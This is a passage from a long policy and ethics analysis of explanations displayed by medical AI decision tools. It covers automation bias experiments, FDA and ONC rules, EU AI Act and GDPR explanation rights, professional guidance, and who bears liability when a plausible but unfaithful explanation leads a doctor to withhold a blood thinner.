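For members of the public, the evidence favours caution with written reasons, even though they raised average accuracy. When the AI was wrong in Xu and colleagues' experiment, similar photographs did more harm than the bare prediction, although the researchers suggest them as a safer alternative because they encourage comparison. A mole app could instead give written reasons only when it advises seeing a doctor. If that advice is wrong, the persuasive text leads to an unnecessary appointment rather than an untreated cancer. This approach might not work and would need testing, since too many false alarms would fill clinics and teach people to ignore the app.

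Primary care doctors have no proven need for an explanation beside every AI diagnosis. A reasonable default is to record the doctor's diagnosis first, then show the AI's diagnosis, its confidence and its past accuracy on similar patients, and offer an explanation if the two diagnoses disagree. Specialists have more to gain from explanations they can check against a scan or photograph. Students should work through a case before they see any AI explanation, and a teacher should check the explanations they learn from.

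These designs still need testing with real patients. Xu's participants judged 12 photographs with no medical history, and GPT-4V was already old when the results appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Nobody can tell from such short sessions whether a busy doctor would still make a real first diagnosis after six months or just type the first thing that came to mind to see the AI's answer. A trial could randomly assign clinics to show the AI's answer before or after the doctor makes a diagnosis, then compare missed diseases, unnecessary referrals and minutes per patient.

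Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive convinced by an AI's polished explanation, so the doctor has to find the right diagnosis and also talk them out of the wrong one. The dermatology experiments tested lay people and doctors separately, but a trial in which patients use the app before the appointment could show whether doctors remain hard to mislead when they hear the AI's reasons from a patient.

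## What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Neither US nor EU law specifically requires a company to run experiments like these before it shows reasons alongside a diagnosis. Regulators do ask for explanations, but they mean different things by the word. Some rules require an explanation of a single output, such as why an alert went off for a particular patient. Others require information about the whole system, such as what data its developers used and how often it is right, which is close to what Theunissen and Browning call an institutional explanation. A rule can require either kind without requiring anyone to check that the explanation is faithful to the model or safe for the people who read it.

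### The American test for software that is not a device

In the United States, a company's duties depend heavily on whether its software counts as a medical device, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical decision support out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software must meet to escape:

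1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a potassium result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

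The FDA's new guidance replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The FDA made a minor correction to the guidance on 29 January. The guidance explains how the agency interprets the statute and does not bind companies, although the statute does.

Under the first condition, any software that reads X-rays, scans or photographs of moles is a device regardless of the explanation it provides, so adding a heat map does not exempt it. Software that advises patients is also a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

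For software that works from a patient's chart, the fourth condition can decide whether the FDA regulates it as a device. A company that meets the other conditions and explains the software's recommendations well enough can sell it without FDA review. Congress thus made explanation a reason for less oversight, assuming that a doctor who can see the basis of a recommendation will catch a bad one. The experiments with wrong advice give that assumption little support. When an explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the doctor may wrongly believe she has reviewed the basis of the advice, and no regulator has reviewed it either.

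### What the FDA recommends disclosing

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers give doctors four kinds of information:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies
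- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The first three describe the system. The fourth comes closer to explaining a single output, since the FDA adds that doctors should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. The FDA also advises developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader.

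Two of the FDA's examples show which software it counts as a device. In the first, software lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure by matching her record to practice guidelines. It names the guidelines, shows how her data match their criteria and reports any missing information. The FDA does not count it as a device. In the second, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the rest of the record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and disclosed its purpose, users and summary performance. The FDA still counts it as a device, partly because the doctor can't tell which data it considered or whether the results would apply to her patients, and has no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

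The developers of the mammogram software could fill that last gap with a list of feature scores. For a model that learned from 100,000 cases, the list would usually be an estimate by a second program, with all the faults that SHAP and LIME can have. The kidney software can be explained exactly, because it follows written criteria and can report which ones the patient met. The FDA asks for an adequate plain-language account "regardless of the complexity of the software", but it does not ask the mammogram developers to show that the listed variables affected the output.

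The recommendation to report missing values is useful because some of the explanations Kamalov examined gave weight to tests that were missing. A doctor who knew that a test was missing would have reason to doubt such an explanation.

The FDA says only that developers may need usability tests "in some cases" to find out whether their design meets the fourth condition. It does not specify which cases, or what a doctor must be able to do for the design to pass. A company could find that nearly all clinicians interpret its software's reasons correctly, as the study of feature scores for a sepsis tool did, without testing whether they would notice a wrong recommendation.

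### Urgent decisions and automation bias

Automation bias, according to the FDA, can mean following incorrect advice or failing to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA reasons that this bias grows when a decision is urgent, because there is no time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, however good the explanation.

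The FDA lists software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Alerts like COMPOSER's fit that description. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

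Many cases fall between those two. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved its treatment of urgency from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still has not defined "time critical". The agency's examples of lightly regulated software include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. Doctors may use the same program for a mild infection, when they have time to consider the recommendation, and for suspected sepsis, when they don't.

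The FDA is right to worry about haste, but automation bias can also occur when there is no emergency. In Jabbour's experiment, biased predictions misled clinicians even though no patient was waiting. Extra time helps only if the doctor can detect the error by inspection.

Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules for software that recommends a single option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The risk is that the software may leave out other appropriate options. A list reminds the doctor that alternatives exist, although Spitzer's experiment with radiologists suggests that a list is not obviously safer.

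Classifying an AI system as a medical device does not guarantee that its explanations will be tested, because the substantial-equivalence route that Babic and colleagues described usually involves no clinical trial.

### The American label for predictive tools

A second set of federal rules covers predictive tools that come with hospital record software, whether or not they are devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. An earlier rule, HTI-1, required developers to disclose what ONC calls source attributes, which became known as the "model card". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes including the tool's developer, funding, intended and out-of-scope uses, training and test data, and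 use of demographic information. The software had to let users open a plain-language description.

The disclosure requirements took effect in January 2025 and covered 31 items, including known risks, validation results and monitoring plans, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools. The required information was about the system as a whole and did not include a reason for any individual patient's score, so it could not have helped a nurse decide whether a particular alert was right. It might have helped a hospital decide whether to buy the first Epic sepsis model, whose developer had identified sepsis from billing codes.

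ONC has now abolished the requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule ends the duties to display source attributes and to manage risks, including the risk that a model's accuracy drifts over time (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the congressional auditor's report on the rule (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), so in early December the old duties have about three weeks left.

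Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* describes a proposal to remove 34 criteria. ONC gave up many of those cuts but kept this one, so the removal was not a side effect of removing many criteria at once.

When ONC proposed removing the model card requirement, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the final rule, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some objected that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, and this seems the better argument. A committee may need to read a model card only once, before a purchase, so how often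 clinicians open it during care doesn't show whether it is useful. A fairer test would have been whether hospitals rejected or adjusted tools because of what they read.

Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the regulatory gap when it concludes that, for tools outside the FDA's device review, only the discrimination rule now sets a federal minimum. A developer that wants to keep its software outside device regulation must still let doctors review the basis of the software's recommendations. The FDA also recommends, but does not require, disclosing much of the information that the old rule made a condition of certification.

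The day after ONC released its rule, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%. The AI may pass uncertain requests to clinicians, so the requests they approved were not necessarily AI errors. These figures came from comparing decisions, which did not require an explanation of any individual decision.

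### The AI Act's duties for makers and hospitals

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to include the vast majority of AI medical devices, including most software for imaging and decision support. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside this category.

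Under *Article 13*, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployers, such as hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply clear and complete instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so a system that cannot explain individual results can still comply.

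The article's goal is still close to appropriate reliance. A written rationale that makes doctors accept more wrong advice probably does not help them use the output appropriately. A regulator could therefore read the article as a reason to require experiments that include wrong recommendations, although it does not mention such experiments.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output with any available interpretation tools, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also let these people remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, since flawed advice from a language model misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI. Article 14 does not require systems to explain each output, or interpretation tools to be faithful.

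None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. On 24 July 2026 the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes an exemption for products already on sale. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a lung-scan reader in July 2028, it can keep selling identical copies after the deadline without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This could matter a good deal where the state runs the hospitals.

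Device makers had wanted more than a delay and asked to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with fewer direct duties. Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise did not include this change, though it gave the European Commission a power to limit overlapping duties. The question is still open because the Commission proposed a revision of device law in December 2025 that would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Articles 13 and 14 might therefore never apply in their present form to AI that reads chest X-rays.

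### A European patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision that affects them on a high-risk AI system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page has the text as it stood in July 2026.

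That sounds like a right for patients, but it covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and most medical AI is high-risk under a different annex. The medical uses in Annex III are mainly about access:

- deciding, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare
- assessing risk and setting prices for health and life insurance
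- sorting emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging patients in emergency care

A woman whom an emergency triage system ranks as low priority could use Article 86, but a woman whose mammogram an AI system wrongly clears generally could not, even if the mistake harms her far more. The case of the man with a low transplant ranking is harder, and might depend on whether the body that runs the waiting list counts as a public authority deciding eligibility for care.

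This scope fits Vredenburgh's argument about contesting decisions better than it fits the argument from informed consent. But Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, and a hospital might provide this without reporting which inputs affected the score. The amendment also postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86 itself, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

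Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about "the logic involved" when a decision with significant effects is based solely on automated processing.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be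 enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

The ruling comes closest of all these texts to requiring faithfulness. A list of plausible factors would not satisfy the ruling if the system had actually used something else. The court's example is a counterfactual, which a company can obtain by changing the data and running the real system again. A judge or regulator can see the protected information and so could check the company's answer, though the court did not set out a method for doing so.

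The right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether that extends to a doctor who nearly always follows a risk score is an open question. If it does not, a patient loses this right to an explanation as soon as a doctor takes a genuine part in the decision, even though doctors often accept wrong advice.

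### Professional and international guidance

The American Medical Association's 2025 policy is firmer than most laws about what clinicians should get. It calls for clinical AI tools to come with safety and efficacy data, and with explanations that doctors and other qualified people can use to interpret and act on the tools' outputs. The AMA says an independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical society, should determine whether an algorithm is explainable, rather than the developer. It also says that protecting intellectual property should not outweigh the need for explanation.

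Under the same policy, explainability cannot replace other proof that a tool is safe and effective, such as randomised trials. This answers the main worry of Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, that explanations will distract from testing, and a professional body could consistently hold both positions.

The third party's usefulness would depend on what it measures. Asking a panel of doctors whether the explanations made sense would measure plausibility, while altering a patient's data and rerunning the model would measure faithfulness. The AMA's definition emphasizes interpreting and acting, which could lead reviewers to test for plausibility. The policy also does not bind companies.

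The World Health Organization included transparency, explainability and intelligibility among six principles in its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. The WHO asks that AI be explainable "to the extent possible" and in a way that suits the audience, and that developers publish enough information about a system for people to discuss its design and use. Its later guidance on large multimodal models, which include chatbots that can read images, warns health workers about automation bias. Governments are not required to adopt these principles, which include no test of whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model works.

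In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". They also encourage developers to design this information around the people who will use it, which is sensible given how differently lay people and doctors responded to the same screens in the dermatology experiments. But the principles are voluntary, and a device whose logic is unavailable can still satisfy them.

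The MHRA has treated explainability mainly as a subject for research. Its 2022 plan for reforming software regulation included work on interpretability called Project Glass Box. In 2024 it started the AI Airlock, a pilot in which companies test products under its supervision to find problems that existing rules do not handle well. Explainability was among the subjects the pilot covered. The findings can inform future rules, but the pilot does not require companies to provide explanations.

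### The requirements compared

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Explanation of a single output | Information about the system | Test that explanations are faithful or safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Final, not binding | Recommended for software that is to escape device rules | Recommended | No, only usability tests "in some cases" |
| US label for predictive tools | Ends 28 December 2026 | No | Required | No |
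| AI Act, Article 13 | Devices: from August 2028 | No, only a description of any explanation function | Required | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Devices: from August 2028 | No | Overseers must be able to understand its limits | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Uncertain before December 2027 | Required on request, for Annex III systems | Only the AI's role in the decision | No |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | In force | Required for solely automated decisions | Only as part of the explanation | Must describe what was actually applied, but no set test |
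| AMA policy | Not law | Expected | Safety and efficacy data | Third party judges explainability, by no set test |
| World Health Organization guidance | Not law | To the extent possible | Expected | No |
| Joint US, Canadian and UK principles | Voluntary | Logic "when available" | Expected | No |
| UK regulator's pilot | Research | No duty | No duty | No duty |

Supporters of a duty to explain can cite the AMA's policy, Article 86 and the GDPR ruling. However, the European rights apply to few medical decisions and are strongest when a decision is fully automated, which is not how most hospitals use AI.

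Rudin's view has had the least influence. None of the texts bans a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and none includes her weaker proposal that companies be required to report how well interpretable models perform the same task. The FDA gives interpretable software a modest advantage, because developers can easily show the basis for a program that follows published criteria. But the agency also accepts machine learning and proprietary algorithms if developers describe them adequately.

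Article 13, the joint principles and the expiring American label all cover disclosure of a system's performance, which partly satisfies people who put testing first. But a duty to report results is weaker than a duty to achieve good ones, and none of the texts makes a randomised trial a condition of using an AI tool. The AMA comes closest, by refusing to accept explanations as a substitute for trials.

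Defenders of approximate explanations would agree with much of this guidance. The phrases "to the extent possible" and "when available" both allow for partial explanations. Páez, however, wanted the limits of an approximation to be fully disclosed. None of the guidance requires developers to state where an explanation stops being accurate, such as the range of pulse rates over which a feature score holds, or to publish how often their explanations are wrong.

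This omission could have let through the faulty program that listed blood sodium as raising the risk of death in almost every case. Its developer could have described the model and its validation accurately, as Article 13 and the FDA call for, and shown sodium as a key variable for each patient. A panel of doctors might have approved, because abnormal sodium is a real danger sign. Comparing the patient's sodium with a typical value and recalculating the score would have revealed the fault, but none of the texts includes that check. Only the GDPR ruling would have made the false reason unlawful, and only if no doctor took part in the decision.

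Regulators and professional bodies also do not require tests of how often clinicians accept wrong recommendations with and without an explanation. A company can currently add fluent explanations to a diagnostic tool without knowing whether they make its mistakes more persuasive. Regulators can ask how people use a device when they review it, and they could ask about the explanations too.

Technical standards are one way such tests could enter European rules. Orrick reports that the Commission must now ask standards bodies for unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product law. If those standards defined what it takes to interpret an output and use it appropriately, they could include a faithfulness check and an experiment with wrong advice before the duties apply to medical devices in August 2028.

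## What developers, hospitals and clinicians owe, and who answers for harm

Until regulators require companies to test the explanations their systems give, people may discover a misleading one only after it has harmed a patient. Suppose a 74-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. A blood thinner would lower his risk of a stroke but raise his risk of bleeding. A decision support system recommends withholding the drug and gives two reasons, a past stomach ulcer and mild anaemia. Both are in his record and are recognised risk factors for bleeding.

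Neither reason affected the recommendation. The developers trained the system on past prescriptions, and the doctors in those records seldom gave blood thinners to people in nursing homes. The man was staying in one for six weeks while a broken hip healed. His doctor reads the two reasons, finds them sensible and does not prescribe the drug. Two months later he has a stroke and loses most of his speech. Experts who review the case think most doctors would have prescribed the drug, because the ulcer had healed nine years earlier and the anaemia was slight.

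### The "bait and switch"

If a law had required the company to explain each recommendation, the company could have pointed to the two reasons on the screen. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that legal demands for the reasons behind an automated decision invite companies to substitute reasons that would fit the decision, found by a program such as LIME or SHAP. One of their examples is a Canadian bill from 2022, since lapsed, that would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction".

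Babic and Cohen compare these programs to a judge's clerk. The judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, sees that everyone granted parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and says that the missing diploma was the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. The prisoner may study for one in vain, and lawyers who want to challenge the judge may attack a rule she never applied. Babic and Cohen call such an explanation a "moral sedative".

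It can also mislead people about what to change. In another of their examples, a law school selects students with a neural network that uses grades and test scores. A simple approximation of the network works well for average applicants. But for someone with a very high test score of 175, it puts the required grade average at about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4.

A complex model may use different factors for different people, just as two patients can follow different branches of the same decision tree, so faithful explanations would vary too. This weakens the part of Babic and Cohen's argument that treats it as a sign of insincerity when LIME explains different people's results differently. A stated reason that could change without affecting the result would be stronger evidence of insincerity.

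Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach also see a persistent gap between what a right to explanation requires and what machine learning can deliver (*The Case Against Explainability*, 2023). Babic and Cohen would rather have lawmakers openly face the trade-off that an interpretable model gives real reasons but may be less accurate. The EU court's later ruling on credit checks narrows the gap only for fully automated decisions, so it would not have helped the man.

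### What the developer owed

The main argument for requiring developers to measure the faithfulness of explanations is that they can change a fact in a patient's record, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. Deleting the ulcer and the anaemia from the man's record would have left the recommendation unchanged, but replacing the nursing home with a home address would have reversed it. Repeating these tests on a few thousand past records would have shown how often the displayed reasons were false.

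Companies can object that experts have no agreed measure of faithfulness. Writing one into law might lock in a bad measure, but leaving it out would let each company choose the measure that most flatters its product. It would be more practical to require companies to publish what happens to the recommendation when each displayed reason is changed, alone and together with the others, using patient records selected by an outside body. Doctors could understand those results without a theory of faithfulness.

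Developers would also need to learn how doctors react to the system's explanations when it is wrong. They should show doctors past cases, some with wrong recommendations, and count how many mistakes the doctors catch with and without the explanations. Asking doctors whether they trust the display is not enough. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real information received about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

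If 80 doctors each judged ten wrong recommendations, half of them shown with reasons, the developer would have 400 decisions with reasons and 400 without, about the minimum the proposed trial in real care would need for each group. A small company might struggle to pay for this, and doctors may be more suspicious in a test than on a ward. These problems justify sharing the cost or using a simpler test for low-risk tools, but a tool that can leave a patient untreated needs the full test.

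Developers could also label approximate explanations as approximate. Babic and Cohen would have the clerk admit that nobody knows why the judge refused parole, and then say that several grounds could support the decision. The man's doctor might have read: "The system advises against a blood thinner. We do not know which facts decided this. An ulcer and anaemia can raise the risk of bleeding." She would still have had to decide whether those risks mattered. A general warning that explanations are approximate would probably do little, since a similar disclaimer about ChatGPT did not help medical students. Developers could instead give a specific warning, for example that removing the displayed reasons changed the recommendation in only 4 of 100 test cases.

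With a result that bad, the developer should not show the reasons, because they would not help doctors predict how the output would change. The decision is harder if removing the reasons from the model's input changes the recommendation for 70 of 100 patients. Withholding every explanation would then deprive doctors of useful information and might lead them to reject more correct advice. The software could instead rerun the model for each patient and hide only the reasons that fail the check.

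American law gives companies an incentive to keep a bad explanation in their software. If removing it leaves doctors unable to review the basis of the software's advice, the company may have to seek FDA review.

### What the hospital owed

Ethics researchers have written less about hospitals than about algorithms. In *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 studies and classified about a third as mainly concerned with transparency and explainability. They report significant gaps in research on the responsibility of organisations. Yet the hospital could have found this fault without any explanation of the model.

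Suppose the hospital had run the system on the records of 400 earlier patients with atrial fibrillation before doctors saw its advice. If the system had recommended withholding the drug from 45 of the 60 nursing-home residents (75%) and 68 of the other 340 patients (20%), frailty might justify some of the difference. Doctors would need to read the 45 residents' charts and decide how many should have had the drug. A small clinic with a dozen such patients a year could not do this and would have to rely on tests at similar hospitals.

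Hospitals also owe their doctors training. Martinho and colleagues cite a survey in which 14.8% of physicians called themselves very familiar with clinical AI tools, and 47.2% reported little or no familiarity. Since a general course on AI did not protect doctors from flawed advice, training should use the system the hospital has bought and include cases it gets wrong.

Once the system is in use, the hospital should monitor how often doctors overrule it. If they reject 15% of its recommendations in January and 2% in June, either the system has improved or the doctors have stopped checking. To find out which, the hospital would have to review a sample of the recommendations that doctors accepted.

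A doctor who receives 30 recommendations in a shift and spends four minutes checking each one needs two hours. If the hospital tells her to review every recommendation but sets aside no time for it, the policy mainly lets the hospital blame her when something goes wrong.

### What the doctor owed

The doctor should have weighed the man's risks of stroke and bleeding before she read the system's reasons. If she had, she would probably have planned to prescribe the drug, and she would have had to resolve her disagreement with the system. Instead she read the system's recommendation and checked only the two facts listed beneath it, which were true.

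She should also have recorded her own assessment, the system's advice and why she followed it. AJMC (2026) reports that Michael Bernstein and Brian Sheppard, who study how jurors view medical AI, emphasise transparency and careful documentation. A full note for every recommendation would take too long, but one or two sentences are reasonable when the advice changes a doctor's plan or the doctor overrules it.

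Copying the system's reasons into the notes would be worse than writing nothing. The next doctor would read "blood thinner withheld because of ulcer and anaemia" as a colleague's judgement and might not reconsider it. If developers later trained a model on those notes, it could learn the same mistake.

The doctor should be just as careful when she speaks to the patient. If she says "The system advised against the drug because of your ulcer," she is making a claim about the model that she cannot verify. She can instead say that the system advised against the drug and that an old ulcer slightly raises the risk of bleeding, and then give her own view.

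### Responsibility without control

It is usually unfair to blame people for something they could not have known or prevented. The doctor could not have known that the nursing home was the deciding factor in the model's recommendation. The explanation hid that fact about the model, but she still knew how old the patient's ulcer was and how slight the anaemia was, and she should have questioned whether they justified the recommendation. She would have had the same duty if a colleague had given her those two reasons.

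She therefore deserves some blame, but probably not most of it. Many competent clinicians accepted wrong advice in the experiments, so her mistake was predictable. The developer chose what the screen would show, the hospital chose how long she had to read it, and both could have tested the system before she used it. Punishing only her would not change the screen, and the next doctor could make the same mistake.

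The answer changes if she could not have checked the medical claim either. Suppose the system had used a pattern in the man's blood tests that no doctor can recognise to estimate his risk of serious bleeding at 12% a year. If the hospital had approved the system for this purpose and told doctors to rely on it, blaming her for relying on it would be unfair. She would still owe the man an honest account of what happened, because a doctor can be answerable for a decision without being at fault.

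An unfaithful explanation can also mislead investigators. Babic and Cohen argue that people need to know the real reasons for a decision before they can assign blame, and that programs like LIME often cannot supply them. Investigators who trusted the explanation on the screen would conclude that the system gave too much weight to old ulcers, and they might correct that but leave the nursing-home pattern in place.

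### What the patient should have known

Martinho and colleagues write that when a system recommends a therapy without an intelligible explanation, it limits the patient's informed consent. One response is to require doctors to disclose that they used AI. A patient who knows this can ask for a second opinion or correct the record, for example by mentioning that he is about to go home. Many courts judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know.

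On the other hand, doctors do not tell patients about every tool they use, such as software that reads heart tracings or checks for drug interactions. If every visit came with an AI notice, patients would soon ignore it. Some might reject good advice because it came from a computer, and a hospital might later claim that the patient had accepted the risk. A bare notice would probably not have saved this man, since it would not have told him that his address mattered.

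A reasonable compromise, close to the proposal in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, is to require disclosure when the system's output changes the doctor's plan or is her main reason for it. For minor uses, a general notice from the hospital would be enough.

Telling a patient that an AI was used is less important than telling him he has a choice. Hospitals ask patients to sign a form before an operation, but nobody asks for a signature when a doctor decides against a drug, so the man may never have learned that he could take one. Suppose that each year, 6 of 100 men like him would have a stroke without the drug and 2 with it, while serious bleeds would rise from 1 to 3. The drug would then prevent four strokes and cause two bleeds. He might have accepted that trade-off if he feared losing his speech to a stroke more than a hospital stay for a bleed. He needed figures like these,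 and needed to know how uncertain they were, before he could consent to going without the drug.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In a malpractice case, a court asks whether the doctor met the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. The displayed reasons could help this doctor because they made the advice look medically sound. They could also hurt her if an expert testifies that they were too weak to justify withholding the drug. Her position would have been worse if the explanation had been faithful and she had still followed the advice, since no doctor could defend denying the patient the drug because of where he was staying. An unfaithful explanation can therefore protect a doctor who relied on it and strengthen the case against the company that supplied it.

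Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. More than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one of the two cases, it was a brain bleed.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
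| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants judged the radiologist most harshly for disagreeing with an AI that was right. The third row also shows that a system's error rate can be useful evidence for a doctor, so she has both a legal and a medical reason to ask for it.

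The same research group then varied when the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the results, published in March 2026. All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had wrongly found no bleed. When the radiologist read the scan only after the AI's warning, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result, 53% did. Recording a first judgement may therefore protect doctors in court, as well as protecting patients, though reading every scan twice takes longer.

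In another experiment, a doctor had to choose a dose of a chemotherapy drug. According to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice, even if it was wrong and harmed the patient. This was especially true when the AI recommended standard care, but participants still supported doctors who followed advice to give nonstandard care that did harm. This experiment is the closest match to the situation of the man's doctor, and it suggests that jurors might treat her leniently.

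Together, these results give doctors a reason to agree with AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that disagreeing is too risky, because if the doctor is wrong, her disagreement will be used against her. Baird worries about the unnecessary scans and tests that result. When a system advises against treatment, the same pressure could leave patients without drugs they need.

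The percentages are a rough guide, because real juries hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. The experiments also did not vary the reasons that the AI displayed. Researchers could test whether a false explanation shifts blame from the doctor to the company by giving jurors the man's case with no displayed reasons, with the ulcer and anaemia as the reasons, or with those reasons and proof that they were false.

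### The new European product liability rules

In a product liability claim, the patient does not have to prove that the company was careless. EU countries must bring a new directive on these claims into national law by 9 December 2026. The text published by the Council of the EU counts software as a product. The man would have to prove that the system was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it.

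A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court deciding this must consider the product's presentation. The man's lawyers could argue that a persuasive false reason is part of that presentation. Telling doctors to check every recommendation would not necessarily protect the company, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The court must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as the directive's example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Given the experiments, it is just as foreseeable that a busy doctor will accept a plausible reason.

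If the man can show that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the system was defective. A company might be tempted not to run faithfulness tests because the results could become evidence, but avoiding them would not give it a good defence. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which would be hard if a simple rerun of the model would have revealed it.

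Proving that the defect caused the stroke is harder, because some patients have strokes even with the drug. On the earlier figures, the drug prevents four of every six strokes, so there is about a 67% chance that it would have prevented his. That would be enough in a court that requires causation to be more likely than not, but some countries require a higher probability. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive lets him show only that the defect was a likely cause, without explaining how the AI works. The court then presumes that the defect caused the stroke, and the company can try to rebut that presumption.

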